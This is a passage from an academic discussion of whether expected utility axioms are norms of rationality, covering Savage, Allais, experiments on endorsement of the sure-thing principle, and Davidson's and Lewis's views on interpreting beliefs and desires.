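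Savage gives the example of making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and you must either use a sixth egg or waste it. You don't know whether it is rotten.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette and five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash |
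| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette and one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

You might also not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette. Savage would then use four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. If one decision may lead to another, he turns the acts into plans, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong".

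Taken to the limit, this approach would require each person to choose a single plan for the rest of their life. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. His theory applies to "small worlds" that people mark off for a particular problem, but he could state no general rule for doing so.

Savage laid down seven postulates about how a person ranks acts. The first, P1, combines completeness and transitivity. If a person's ranking satisfies all seven, it orders acts by expected utility, with probabilities derived from the ranking itself. If you would rather bet on the egg being good than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, you consider a good egg more probable than heads.

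Savage's postulate P5 bears on whether the theory presupposes that the agent has ends. P1 allows a person to be indifferent between all acts. Savage interpreted this as the case of a person who "simply doesn't care what happens to him". He thought it imaginable but uninteresting, and excluded it with P5, which requires the person to prefer at least one outcome to another. P5 does not require the person to want either outcome for its own sake, or to have a reason for the preference.

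### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduces his best-known principle with a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and decides that he would. He decides the same about the Democrat, and concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage knew of no other principle for decisions, except perhaps P1, that people accept so readily.

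This version of the principle refers to what a person would prefer on learning something, and none of Savage's other terms covers knowledge. He therefore replaced it with P2, a postulate about acts. Suppose two acts give the same outcome as each other in every state outside some event B. Under P2, their ranking depends only on what they give inside B, so replacing the outcomes they share outside B with any other shared outcomes doesn't change the ranking.

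Suppose a man must choose between two acts. If the Democrat wins, the first act gives him a boat and the second gives him a car. If the Republican wins, he gets $1,000 either way. If he prefers the first act, P2 requires him to still prefer it when the $1,000 is replaced under both acts by $10,000 or by a parking fine.

P2 is Savage's counterpart of independence. Both reflect the idea that an agent should ignore whatever the options have in common, but independence applies to lotteries and their probabilities, while P2 applies to acts and the states in which they yield their outcomes.

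### "To police my own decisions"

Savage says that people can read his postulates either as predictions of behaviour or as a "logic-like criterion of consistency". He points out that the same is true of logic. We can often predict that someone who believes certain propositions will also believe what follows from them, but this is crude psychology. People make logical slips, and if they always believed everything that followed from their beliefs, nobody would need to study mathematics. Logic is mainly valuable because it helps us find inconsistencies in our beliefs. Savage wanted to use his postulates similarly, "to police my own decisions for consistency" and to settle complicated decisions by way of simpler ones.

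Savage admitted that he could not say much about why anyone should want consistent preferences. He imagined a critic who reasoned well but violated the postulates, and who thought it more sensible to follow personal taste than a theory Savage had made up. Savage did not see how to refute this person and could only report his own experience. When he noticed that he had preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he noticed that he held contradictory beliefs. When he looked at the three preferences side by side, he found that at least one of them was no longer a preference.

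This defence fits awkwardly with Savage's account of preference. He thought it very important that decisions, not answers to introspective questions, determine what a person prefers. But a record of his decisions, like the shopkeeper's record in the previous section, would look the same whether he had corrected a mistake or changed his tastes. Savage's discomfort distinguishes the two, and he knows about it by introspection.

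The comparison with logic is also weaker than it looks. If someone believes both that it will rain and that it won't, one of the beliefs is false, but nothing similar makes one of three circular preferences false. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) proposed a more modest role for the theory, in which analysing a decision by expected utility means arguing that it resembles a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance. That argument may be convincing for some decisions but not others, and sometimes a different argument is better.

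### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to Savage came from the French economist Maurice Allais. Both attended the conference on risk in Paris in May 1952 at which Samuelson spoke. Mongin found no trace of Allais's example in the proceedings. It first appears in a long paper that Allais worked on that summer, though he had probably tried it on Savage in a conversation outside the sessions. Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million French francs. The dollar version now in common use has these choices:

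- Gamble 1 gives $1 million for certain. Gamble 2 gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 gives an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing. Gamble 4 gives a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk losing a guaranteed fortune. Many of them also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both preferences. Below, u(5), u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing.

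1. The agent prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, so u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0).
2. Subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides gives 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).
3. The agent prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, so 0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0).
4. Subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides gives 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

Line 4 contradicts line 2 whatever the three utilities are, so the kind of risk aversion that Bernoulli described cannot explain the preferences.

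A second derivation shows that the conflict is with independence. Let M be $1 million for certain, let N be nothing for certain, and let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. We can then write the four gambles as mixtures of M, N and L.

1. Gamble 1 is 0.11M + 0.89M, and Gamble 2 is 0.11L + 0.89M.
2. Both contain the same 89% share of M. By independence, an agent who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 prefers M to L.
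3. Gamble 3 is 0.11M + 0.89N, and Gamble 4 is 0.11L + 0.89N.
4. Both contain the same 89% share of N. By independence, an agent who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 prefers L to M.

The agent cannot prefer both M to L and L to M. As Mongin notes, this derivation also assumes that Gamble 2 is the same option as a two-stage draw in which L is one of the prizes. Someone could therefore make Allais's choices because they object to that assumption rather than to independence. Most theorists have nevertheless blamed independence, partly because it is easier to build alternative theories that keep the other assumption.

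### How Savage changed his mind

When Savage first saw the choices, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, he immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to those preferences when he wrote his book, but by then he had found another way to look at the problem, as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. The lottery looks like this, with the prizes from the version above in millions of dollars:

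| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the ticket drawn is numbered from 12 to 100, Savage's choice in either pair makes no difference. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2. Both choices then depend on whether he would exchange a certain gift for ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as large. He preferred to keep the gift, so he continued to prefer Gamble 1 and changed his other preference to Gamble 3. "I have corrected an error", he wrote, although he allowed that in one sense preferences are subjective and cannot be wrong. He compared himself to the car buyer with the radio, described in the first section.

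Allais specified only probabilities in the original problem, and Savage's table adds which tickets win. If Gamble 4 paid out on tickets 12 to 21 instead of 2 to 11, its probabilities would be unchanged, but Gambles 3 and 4 would no longer match on tickets 12 to 100. The sure-thing principle by itself would then not rule out Allais's preferences. Savage must also assume that the agent does not care which tickets win, as long as the number of winning tickets is the same. Few people would object to this assumption.

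Savage allowed that others might react differently than he did. He wrote that anyone who still holds such preferences "after thorough deliberation" must abandon or modify the sure-thing principle, because that kind of conflict is intolerable in a normative theory. He noted that, for a similar reason, Bernoulli had given up average money as a guide.

### What Allais thought the case showed

Mongin argues that Allais meant his example as an objection to expected utility as a norm, though textbooks often present it as evidence that the theory makes false predictions. Allais thought everyone already agreed that the theory was false of "the real man", and wanted to know whether it was true of "the rational man". Saying that rational people satisfy the axioms would not settle this, because one could then ask the same question about the axioms.

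Allais offered two ways to answer, one of which was an abstract definition of rationality. As Małecka quotes him, people are rational if their ends are consistent with one another and they use means appropriate to those ends. Allais took this to require an ordered ranking, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for one gamble over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize and a better chance of reaching some. These conditions are weaker than independence, and Allais's preferences satisfy all of them. Unlike Savage's postulates, the definition refers to ends, but it allows a person more freedom in pursuing them.

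The other way was to study how people whom everyone regards as rational actually choose, which Allais called "the experimental definition of rationality". His example is part of this argument. He thought a very prudent person may reasonably value certainty, which only Gamble 1 provides, and may reasonably go for the larger prize when certainty is unavailable, as in Gambles 3 and 4. Allais also argued that the chances in a gamble can complement one another. Eleven chances in a hundred of winning $1 million have a different significance when the other eighty-nine also win $1 million, because the prize is then certain.

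Von Neumann and Morgenstern had denied that alternatives can complement each other when the agent will get only one of them. Savage's ticket table depends on the same denial. After the draw, the undrawn tickets do not affect what the agent receives. But Allais's prudent person chooses before the draw, when all hundred tickets are still possible, and cares about the whole spread of prizes. Savage uses the table to invite the agent to set this concern aside, but the table does not show that the concern is mistaken. Buchak later developed a decision rule that gives weight to such concerns and permits Allais's preferences. Other writers have kept the axioms by describing the outcomes in more detail.

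Mongin finds two conclusions in Allais's writings. The weaker one is that a rational person may violate expected utility theory, and the stronger one is that some rational people would act irrationally if they obeyed it. Allais's reasons for prudence support only the weaker conclusion, because they show that a person could have grounds for the disputed choices but don't show that anyone must make them. Mongin thinks the stronger conclusion would follow for a person who had adopted a general rule that permits only those choices.

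In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, gave another case. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. For the same prize, many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow also wins, so these preferences violate P2. According to Małecka, Ellsberg held that people who reflect do not adopt expected utility as their guide when probabilities are this unclear.

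### Whether failed predictions caused the turn to norms

Małecka describes a dispute over why economists came to regard the theory as normative. Historians including Wade Hands and Catherine Herfeld hold that economists used it mainly to explain behaviour until the mid-1950s. On their account, when evidence went against the theory, economists kept it and began to treat it as a standard. Hands raises the possibility that this was a "defensive methodological move", which saved the theory by finding it another use.

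Moscati and Mongin reply that the discussion of norms came before the experiments. Marschak published his normative account in 1950, and Samuelson accepted independence as a norm that same year. At the Paris conference Marschak called the theory "too rigid" to describe behaviour. Allais said there that Savage freely conceded it did not apply to real people, and Savage did not object. Only Friedman made a sustained attempt to defend the theory as an empirical generalisation. Rigorous experiments with Allais's choices did not begin until the 1960s, so they cannot have led Marschak, Samuelson or Savage to treat the axioms as norms.

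This chronology is convincing about those three, but it does not show that the theory's poor fit with behaviour was irrelevant to them. Samuelson told the conference that he had given up the theory's empirical validity and would defend its normative interest, though experiments did not prompt this change. The two sides may also be describing different periods. Mongin himself says that Hands uses "normative turn" for something that happened in the 1970s, when Kahneman and Tversky studied how people choose and left the question of how they should choose to expected utility theorists. By then experimenters had plenty of evidence against the theory as a description. That evidence could be a major reason for the widespread view that economics needs separate theories of how people choose and how they ought to choose, even if the first people to defend the norm did not need such evidence.

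### Asking people whether they accept the axioms

Savage's defence depends on a claim about what people accept after reflection, which psychologists can test. Morgenstern later put the claim as a prediction. He called the theory "absolutely convincing" and expected most people who deviated from it to readjust their behaviour if someone explained the theory and their deviation to them. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, likewise treat it as an empirical question whether people with circular preferences wish they chose differently.

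An experiment that only records choices cannot show whether people accept the axioms as norms. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also asked them to choose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. As Allais would have expected, 61% chose the certain sum in the first pair and the larger prize in the second, but we cannot tell from this how many of them would have defended their choices.

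In a study published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon tested whether 38 business executives accepted the axiom. As Mongin describes it, the executives first made choices similar to Allais's, presented as business decisions. They then read two prepared answers, supposedly from other participants. One obeyed the axiom and gave a reason, and the other violated it and appealed to the value of certainty. Each executive chose between the two answers and explained the choice in writing. After further rounds with small variations, MacCrimmon interviewed the executives, and they then moved towards the axiom. But he did not report how many ended up with choices that matched their stated reasons. The executives may also have taken his explanations in the interview as a hint about the right answer.

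Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky left out the interview in 1974. In their first experiment, 29 people answered Allais's choice problems. Those who violated the axiom then read an argument like Savage's against their choices, and those who obeyed it read one like Allais's. Everyone then chose again, and 17 of the 29 ended with Allais's preferences. A second group read and rated both arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then mostly chose as Savage recommended. Slovic and Tversky drew no firm conclusion.

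In the same year, Herbert Moskowitz let participants discuss the arguments with one another before they chose again. Their choices moved towards expected utility, though a substantial share kept Allais's preferences.

In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to make choices and to rate general rules from 0 to 10. Some of the rules restated axioms, and others, such as a rule to prefer certainty in some circumstances, contradicted them. On average, people rated the certainty rule above the rules based on expected utility. In problems like Allais's, 10 of the 19 made choices entirely consistent with expected utility, yet even these 10 rated the certainty rule higher on average than the expected utility rules. Average ratings were above 5 even for rules that conflicted, which suggests that people tended to agree with whatever rule they read.

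These early studies were small, and some of the choices were hypothetical. In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck published an experiment with real payments that reversed the usual order. They first asked people which axioms they wanted to apply to all their choices, and 83% wanted to follow the sure-thing principle. Of those people, 75% then violated it. When people whose choices had broken their own rule were shown the conflict and allowed to resolve it, 34% changed the choices, 16% dropped the rule, and about half did neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are mainly mistakes. People were indeed about twice as likely to change the choices as to drop the rule, but only about a third corrected their choices as Savage had.

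A later online experiment run from the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's first design with 147 people and real payments. The lotteries appeared as strips of tickets numbered 1 to 100, and tickets 26 to 100 gave the same result whichever lottery a person chose. As in the original, participants read only the argument against their own first choices.

| First choices | Argument they read | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
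|---|---|---|---|
| 87 people obeyed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 people violated it | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

There were 60 violators before the arguments and 61 after, but 65 of the 147 people had switched sides. Of those who read Savage's argument, 53% were persuaded, while 36% of those who read Allais's adopted his preferences. Before the arguments, violators were about evenly divided between Allais's pattern and the opposite one, in which a person takes the safer lottery only in the second choice. Afterwards the violations were more systematic, with 50 of the 61 violators showing Allais's pattern.

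Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants considered the sure-thing principle in general terms, and most liked it. The Osnabrück participants instead saw what it implied for a particular pair of choices, alongside an argument for one side. The principle seems to appeal to people more in the abstract than when they see what they would have to give up to follow it. Neither experiment supports Morgenstern's prediction that most people who violate the theory will accept it once they understand it.

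### What acceptance can justify

If a person accepts the sure-thing principle and wants to keep it, choices that violate it are mistakes by that person's own standard. An adviser can point this out without relying on any view about what the person should want. But as with the car buyer, the principle does not determine which choice to change. Savage could have satisfied it just as well by giving up his preference for Gamble 1.

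Whether people accept an axiom can also depend on how someone presents the problem. Bell and his co-authors imagine a Ms Jones who must choose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of every 100 patients who have treatment A, 10 die during treatment and 38 live at least five years. With B, nobody dies during treatment, but only 26 live that long. An adviser represents the patients as 100 balls, each labelled with one result for A and one for B, arranges the labels so that 78 balls carry the same result for both treatments, and removes those 78. On the remaining 22, A means 10 deaths during treatment and 12 patients who live at least five years, while B means 1 death in the first year and 21 between the first and fifth years. Ms Jones prefers an even chance of dying during treatment or living at least five years to certain death between the first and fifth years. The 22 balls favour A slightly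 more than that comparison does, so by the adviser's reasoning she should choose A.

The adviser reasons as Savage did with his tickets. But Ms Jones might ask whether she would learn, after choosing A, what B would have given her, because the comparison would affect how she felt. Bell and colleagues do not say that she would be wrong to care about this. Removing the 78 balls helps her only if it removes nothing that matters to her.

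The axioms are themselves a way of presenting expected utility. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues observe in *What are axiomatizations good for?* (2019) that many people think it strange to maximise a function when emotions or human values are at stake, but the same people may readily accept completeness and transitivity. A representation theorem can then persuade them to accept the maximising as well. Gilboa and colleagues call this rhetoric, by which they mean honest persuasion, and compare it to a framing effect, in which a different description of the same thing makes it more attractive. But the theorem proves an equivalence, so a person who is surer of Allais's preferences than of independence can also use it as a reason to reject independence.

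The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that a choice is irrational for a person if they would be embarrassed by it after someone explained what was wrong with it. By this test, Savage's first answers were irrational for him, because he wanted to take them back. Allais heard the arguments and stood by his preferences, so they were rational for him. Under this definition, it makes sense to try to talk people into consistency, but a critic has no authority over someone who understands the criticism and is unmoved.

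The test also classifies some people as rational for poor reasons. Gilboa accepts that a person may persist in Allais's choices only because they did not follow the explanation, and that the test would then count those choices as rational. It would do the same for a person who persists because they dislike changing their mind. Mongin suggests a stricter procedure in which people make choices, rate general rules and then face new choices. Only those whose later choices match the rules they endorsed would count as rational, and the experimenter would see which rules this group favoured. In a 2017 doctoral thesis cited by Mongin, Vincent Eli tried a similar procedure and found that, among the people it classified as rational, more supported an Allais-style certainty rule than an expected utility rule.

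Even a perfect test of this kind would show only what people endorse. Many gamblers would agree, after some thought, that a run of reds makes black more likely on the next spin, but they would be wrong. Endorsement might be better evidence for the axioms, since no fact like the behaviour of a roulette wheel can show a preference to be false. But accepting this means giving up much of Savage's comparison with logic, because a valid argument stays valid even if most people reject it.

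Małecka argues that the label "rational" does not make the axioms normative. Economists may define rational preferences as those that satisfy the axioms, but a definition does not tell anyone to be rational in that sense. Adding that people who want to be rational ought to satisfy the axioms does not help, Małecka argues, because advice of this form can be drawn from any theory of behaviour. People who want to be altruistic could use a theory of altruism to decide how to act, and nobody calls that theory normative for that reason.

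Małecka raises a similar doubt about the philosopher Francesco Guala's description of the debate after Allais as "normative falsification". Guala argues that decision theorists tested expected utility against an informal idea of rationality, much as scientists test a hypothesis against data, and dropped independence because the informal idea did not require it. Małecka answers that falsification means comparing a theory with evidence. In her view, theorists who revise a theory to fit their convictions about rationality let their values guide research, as scientists often do, and this does not make the result a prescription.

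Małecka's argument counts against Marschak, who moved directly from a definition of rational behaviour to claims about which decisions are advisable. It has less force against Savage, who did not try to derive an obligation from a definition and relied instead on people often wishing to be consistent. People who have that wish can use his postulates as advice in the conditional form that Małecka allows, but Savage needs a further reason why anyone else should be consistent. Defenders of the axioms have often pointed to the losses that inconsistent people may suffer, for example in a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the person worse off. Małecka grants that such arguments show a benefit in satisfying the axioms. As with Ramsey's bettor, that benefit matters only to someone who minds the loss.

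## The axioms as conditions for having beliefs and desires at all (from 1957)

Savage could not refute a critic who reasoned well and saw no need for consistent preferences. The American philosopher Donald Davidson came to think that nobody could reject consistency altogether, because a person whose preferences were mostly inconsistent would not have preferences at all. On this view, largely conforming to the axioms is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. The axioms are therefore "constitutive" of belief and desire, rather than advice or ordinary empirical claims. Davidson reached this view after several years of testing expected utility theory in experiments.

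### Davidson's experiments at Stanford

Davidson joined the philosophy department at Stanford in January 1951, a few months after Patrick Suppes. Suppes (2006) recalls in *Memories of Donald Davidson* that by early 1954 the two were discussing how to measure expected utility by experiment. Neither had ever run an experiment, so they recruited Sidney Siegel, a graduate student in psychology. The three ran several experiments in 1954 and reported them in *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957).

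They adapted Ramsey's method, which needs a neutral, half-believed event, and used a die marked with nonsense syllables to produce one. According to Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), people still grew attached to particular syllables, for instance when one came up three times in a row. A run of wins or losses also made them optimistic or pessimistic about later bets. The experimenters therefore used three dice in turn and postponed the payments.

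At this stage they treated the axioms as hypotheses. *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology* (Lee, 2010) points out that the 1957 book allows that the axioms might fail. If the predictions turned out false, the experimenters would have to revise the formal model, how they had applied it to behaviour, or both.

Davidson then ran an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith in which people made choices over several sessions. Some choices were intransitive at first, but people became steadily more consistent, and after six sessions all of them were almost perfectly consistent. Nobody had rewarded them or told them how they were doing. Davidson also pooled each person's choices from all the sessions and treated the option chosen more often in each pair as the one the person really preferred. On that assumption, there had been almost no inconsistency from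 the start.

A theory with fixed preferences could not predict this, since merely making choices changed later ones. Davidson could not construct a formal theory that explained it, and he gave up experimental psychology. In 1976 he wrote that decision theory, once preference is clearly defined in terms of behaviour, is "eminently testable, and palpably false". But in a 1974 essay, "Psychology as Philosophy", he also took the experiment to show how easily we can interpret choices as consistent. When inconsistencies fade without any teaching, we tend to decide that they were only apparent and attribute them to failures of perception or execution.

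Lee doubts that the results justified so strong a conclusion. Physicists study motion on frictionless planes and add friction later, and Davidson could have kept transitivity as a similar simplification. Lee also notes that the 1957 definitions hid some inconsistencies, because they counted a person as indifferent between A and B if she chose A on one occasion and B on another. Kahneman and Tversky did not use this definition, so they could describe such a person as having reversed a preference, and they found that people do this when the same gamble is reworded. Davidson's pooling also hid inconsistencies, because he discarded the less frequent choices before looking for cycles. The pooled choices were still informative, since they would have shown any stable circular preference.

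### Preference compared with length

In passages that Lee quotes, Davidson compares attributing preferences with measuring length or mass. Suppose you compare three rods two at a time, and the first seems longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. You would suspect that a rod had expanded or that you had been careless, rather than conclude that length is sometimes circular. If every such explanation failed, you would start to doubt that you were comparing lengths, because no three numbers could fit the results.

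Davidson found it hard to describe an experiment that would persuade us that "heavier than" is not transitive. He thought it was also hard, though less so, to say what would convince us that someone preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time.

Davidson's claim goes further than the view that the axioms are tools of measurement. On that view, a person who violates them may still have beliefs and desires, just as water near freezing has a temperature even though it makes a poor thermometer. Davidson claims that a person whose choices depart far enough from the axioms has no beliefs or desires to measure. The comparison with measuring length supports this only up to a point. Careful measurements of rods don't produce cycles, but people do sometimes choose in cycles, and we can often still understand what they wanted each time.

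A separate argument concerns how we tell one belief from another. In "Incoherence and Irrationality", a 1985 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson points out that a belief would hardly be the belief that it is about to rain if it did not tend to make someone who wants to stay dry take an umbrella. Such connections partly determine which belief or desire someone has, and a belief or desire can't lose most of them and stay the same.

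Davidson recalls walking into his neighbours' house in Princeton, thinking it was his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he took it as a kindness, and when he noticed that the furniture had changed, he assumed that his wife had moved it. He realised his mistake only when he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own. We can say exactly what he wrongly believed, because he sat down and accepted the drink as someone would who thought he was at home. If his other thoughts and actions had not fitted that belief, we would have had less reason to attribute it to him. Davidson writes that the more flamboyant the irrationality we ascribe to someone, the less clear it is how to describe any of their attitudes.

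Davidson also argued that choices alone don't show what a person has chosen. A man who takes an apple instead of a pear may prefer apples, red things or whatever is on his left. He concluded that a theory of decision must include a theory of what people mean by their words. Suppes (1985) disagreed in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*. An experimenter can vary the colour and position of the fruit, much as a physicist rules out other causes of a particle's movement, and psychologists study which sugar solutions animals prefer without interpreting any speech. This is a good answer to the claim about language, but an experimenter who infers from many trials that an animal likes sweetness must assume that its tastes stay the same from one trial to the next, which is itself a small assumption of coherence.

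### Lewis's principle for assigning beliefs and desires

The philosopher David Lewis made expected utility an explicit principle of interpretation in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person but nothing about what the person believes, wants or means, and asked how the physical facts determine these. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call the person Karla in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*.

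Lewis's Rationalization Principle requires the interpreter to give Karla beliefs and desires on which her behaviour maximises expected utility. His Principle of Charity requires the beliefs to be reasonable in light of her evidence. If Karla takes an umbrella, she may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want shade. The interpreter can't tell which from a single choice, but might be able to from a large pattern of choices.

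Lewis regarded decision theory as a systematic statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice, "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Buchak reports that Lewis treated the Rationalization Principle as something close to a statement true by virtue of its meaning. On this account, Karla's tendency to do what she expects will get her what she wants is not something we discover in the way we discover her height.

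A representation theorem appears to supply the method. Lewis and Davidson both relied on one that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions, and we can think of them as ranking by how much they would welcome the news that each is true. If Karla's ranking satisfies the axioms, the interpreter can derive probabilities and utilities from it.

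### How an agent can break a constitutive axiom

If the axioms are constitutive, it is hard to see how anyone could violate them. The following three claims can't all be true:

- Anyone who violates the axioms has no beliefs or desires, and so is not an agent.
- People are agents.
- People violate the axioms.

The second claim is not in serious doubt. To deny the third, an interpreter would have to explain away every violation, for instance by redescribing the person's options. Buchak objects that the norm would then forbid nothing. The interpreter also couldn't distinguish someone who tries to maximise expected utility and slips from someone who is trying to do something else. Buchak therefore weakens the first claim, so that an agent needs only to come close to satisfying the axioms. Her interpreter can then work from the coherent set of preferences closest to the agent's own.

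Suppose someone compares five houses and nine of their ten preferences fit the order A, B, C, D, E, but they prefer E to A. Reversing that one preference makes the ranking consistent, and no other single change does. In other cases, counting changes doesn't single out one ranking. Davidson's 1985 essay describes a renter who prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each time the extra cost seems modest. But the renter prefers the small house to the large one because the $400 difference is too great. Reversing any one of the three preferences makes them consistent, so three rankings are equally close. Buchak allows for other ways to judge closeness, such as which values the agent would endorse when thinking clearly, or which ranking best fits what the agent says.

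Buchak must also explain why the beliefs and desires of an idealised counterpart should belong to the actual person. She answers that to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, whether or not one succeeds. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill and gets 47 instead of 57 is still trying to find the total. Similarly, the idealised preferences are the ones the agent is trying to act on, though the agent need not be conscious of this. The interpreter therefore assumes only that the agent more or less follows the norm, even though the norm applies to all the agent's preferences.

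A drawback of the method is that it always attributes coherent beliefs and desires, even to someone whose beliefs actually conflict. Buchak suggests that an interpreter might give special weight to some preferences, such as those about small bets, or might treat a person as being of two minds if their preferences divide naturally into two coherent groups.

Buchak's claim about aims also explains why she thinks interpreters need the right norm. The norm determines which sets of preferences count as ideal. If a person has Allais's preferences, an interpreter who uses expected utility will treat at least one of them as a mistake. An interpreter who uses Buchak's own rule, which permits both, may find no mistake and attribute different desires to the person. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg object that real people are not close enough to maximising expected utility for such interpretation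 to work. Buchak replies that people may come closer to some other norm.

Normative criticism in turn depends on interpretation. Buchak traces inconsistent preferences to conflicting beliefs, conflicting desires, or a failure to connect the two with preferences, and a critic must interpret the person to tell which it is. By interpreting the person, the critic can also see what each possible correction would involve. If the car buyer from the first section really wants the $200 more than the radio, refusing to pay extra for the radio would bring the buyer's preferences into line with that desire, while deciding that the radio is worth $200 would mean changing the desire.

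Neither dependence makes the argument circular. A critic can check preferences against the axioms without knowing the beliefs and desires behind them, and Buchak thinks arguments about rationality, not findings about behaviour, must decide which norm is correct.

### Whether preferences settle what someone believes

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine whether representation theorems can do what Lewis's interpreter needs. They argue that no existing theorem can, because each one leaves Karla's beliefs underdetermined, makes demands that no real person comes close to meeting, or requires information that the interpreter can't get from physical facts.

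Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory makes modest demands, but preferences then fix only the product of each proposition's probability and utility. Let X be "it will snow in London in December and I will have a successful career", and let Y be the same with Copenhagen in place of London. Suppose that Karla is especially fond of snow in London. Both of these assignments can fit her preferences, on a scale where a proposition that is bound to be true has utility 0:

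| | Probability of X | Utility of X | Probability of Y | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 0.20 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second assignment | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.375 | 0.67 |

Probability times utility is 0.60 for X and 0.25 for Y in both rows. To get the second row, we multiply each probability by 1 + u/2, where u is the proposition's original utility, and divide the utility by the same amount. Doing this for every proposition leaves Karla's preferences unchanged, provided that nothing had a utility of −2 or lower. But X is less probable than Y on the first assignment and more probable on the second. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that this can happen with any two logically independent propositions that are not close to impossible or neutral in value. In fact Karla must also value the two differently, since with equal utilities both probabilities change in the same proportion,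 but her preferences still leave many of her beliefs unsettled.

Davidson regarded such leftover freedom as harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But converting temperatures never changes which of two days was warmer, while switching between these two assignments changes which proposition Karla is said to find more likely.

Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but it requires Karla to have preferences about impossible acts. For every outcome, the theorem requires an act that produces it in every state of the world. A later version needs only two such acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that even this version requires an act with the same outcome whether a meteorite wipes out humanity or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. It is implausible that anyone needs preferences about such acts in order to have beliefs.

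Other theorists avoid both problems by adding information. The philosopher James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla is more confident of, because her preferences do not reveal them. The philosopher Richard Bradley adds her preferences between conditionals, such as "if there is chicken, there will be white wine" and "if there is beef, there will be beer". If an interpreter offers Karla a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, her choice won't show which conditional she would rather have true.

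A defender of Savage's theorem could require only that Karla's preferences can be extended to a set that satisfies the axioms, so that she need not have considered impossible acts. But her preferences may have many such extensions, with different probabilities, which would again leave her beliefs underdetermined. Lewis answered that if two interpretations fit equally well, either Karla's attitudes are themselves unsettled, like the confused desires of a compulsive thief, or we have not yet found all the principles of interpretation. The Principle of Charity might help us choose between the two assignments, since one may fit her evidence better. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the interpreter could not apply it without already knowing how Karla understands her evidence and what she believed before she got it. They do not claim to rule out every possible theorem, but they think it would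 be foolhardy to expect one that works.

Their argument damages Lewis's account, which needed the physical facts and his principles to settle what Karla believes and wants. It does less damage to Davidson's claim that a creature without a largely rational pattern has no beliefs or desires, because a pattern can be necessary without being sufficient. Buchak's interpreter can start from what people say as well as from physical facts.

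### Why a constitutive standard should bind anyone

In Davidson's essay, the renter answers the charge of irrationality by saying "those are your standards of rationality, not mine". Davidson considers several replies. He could say that people should choose an option to which they prefer no other, but the renter would happily take the large house if all three were available. He could also offer bets on which the renter would lose whatever happened, but he admits that this argument needs questionable assumptions. It is related to the money pump that he, Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey had described in 1955.

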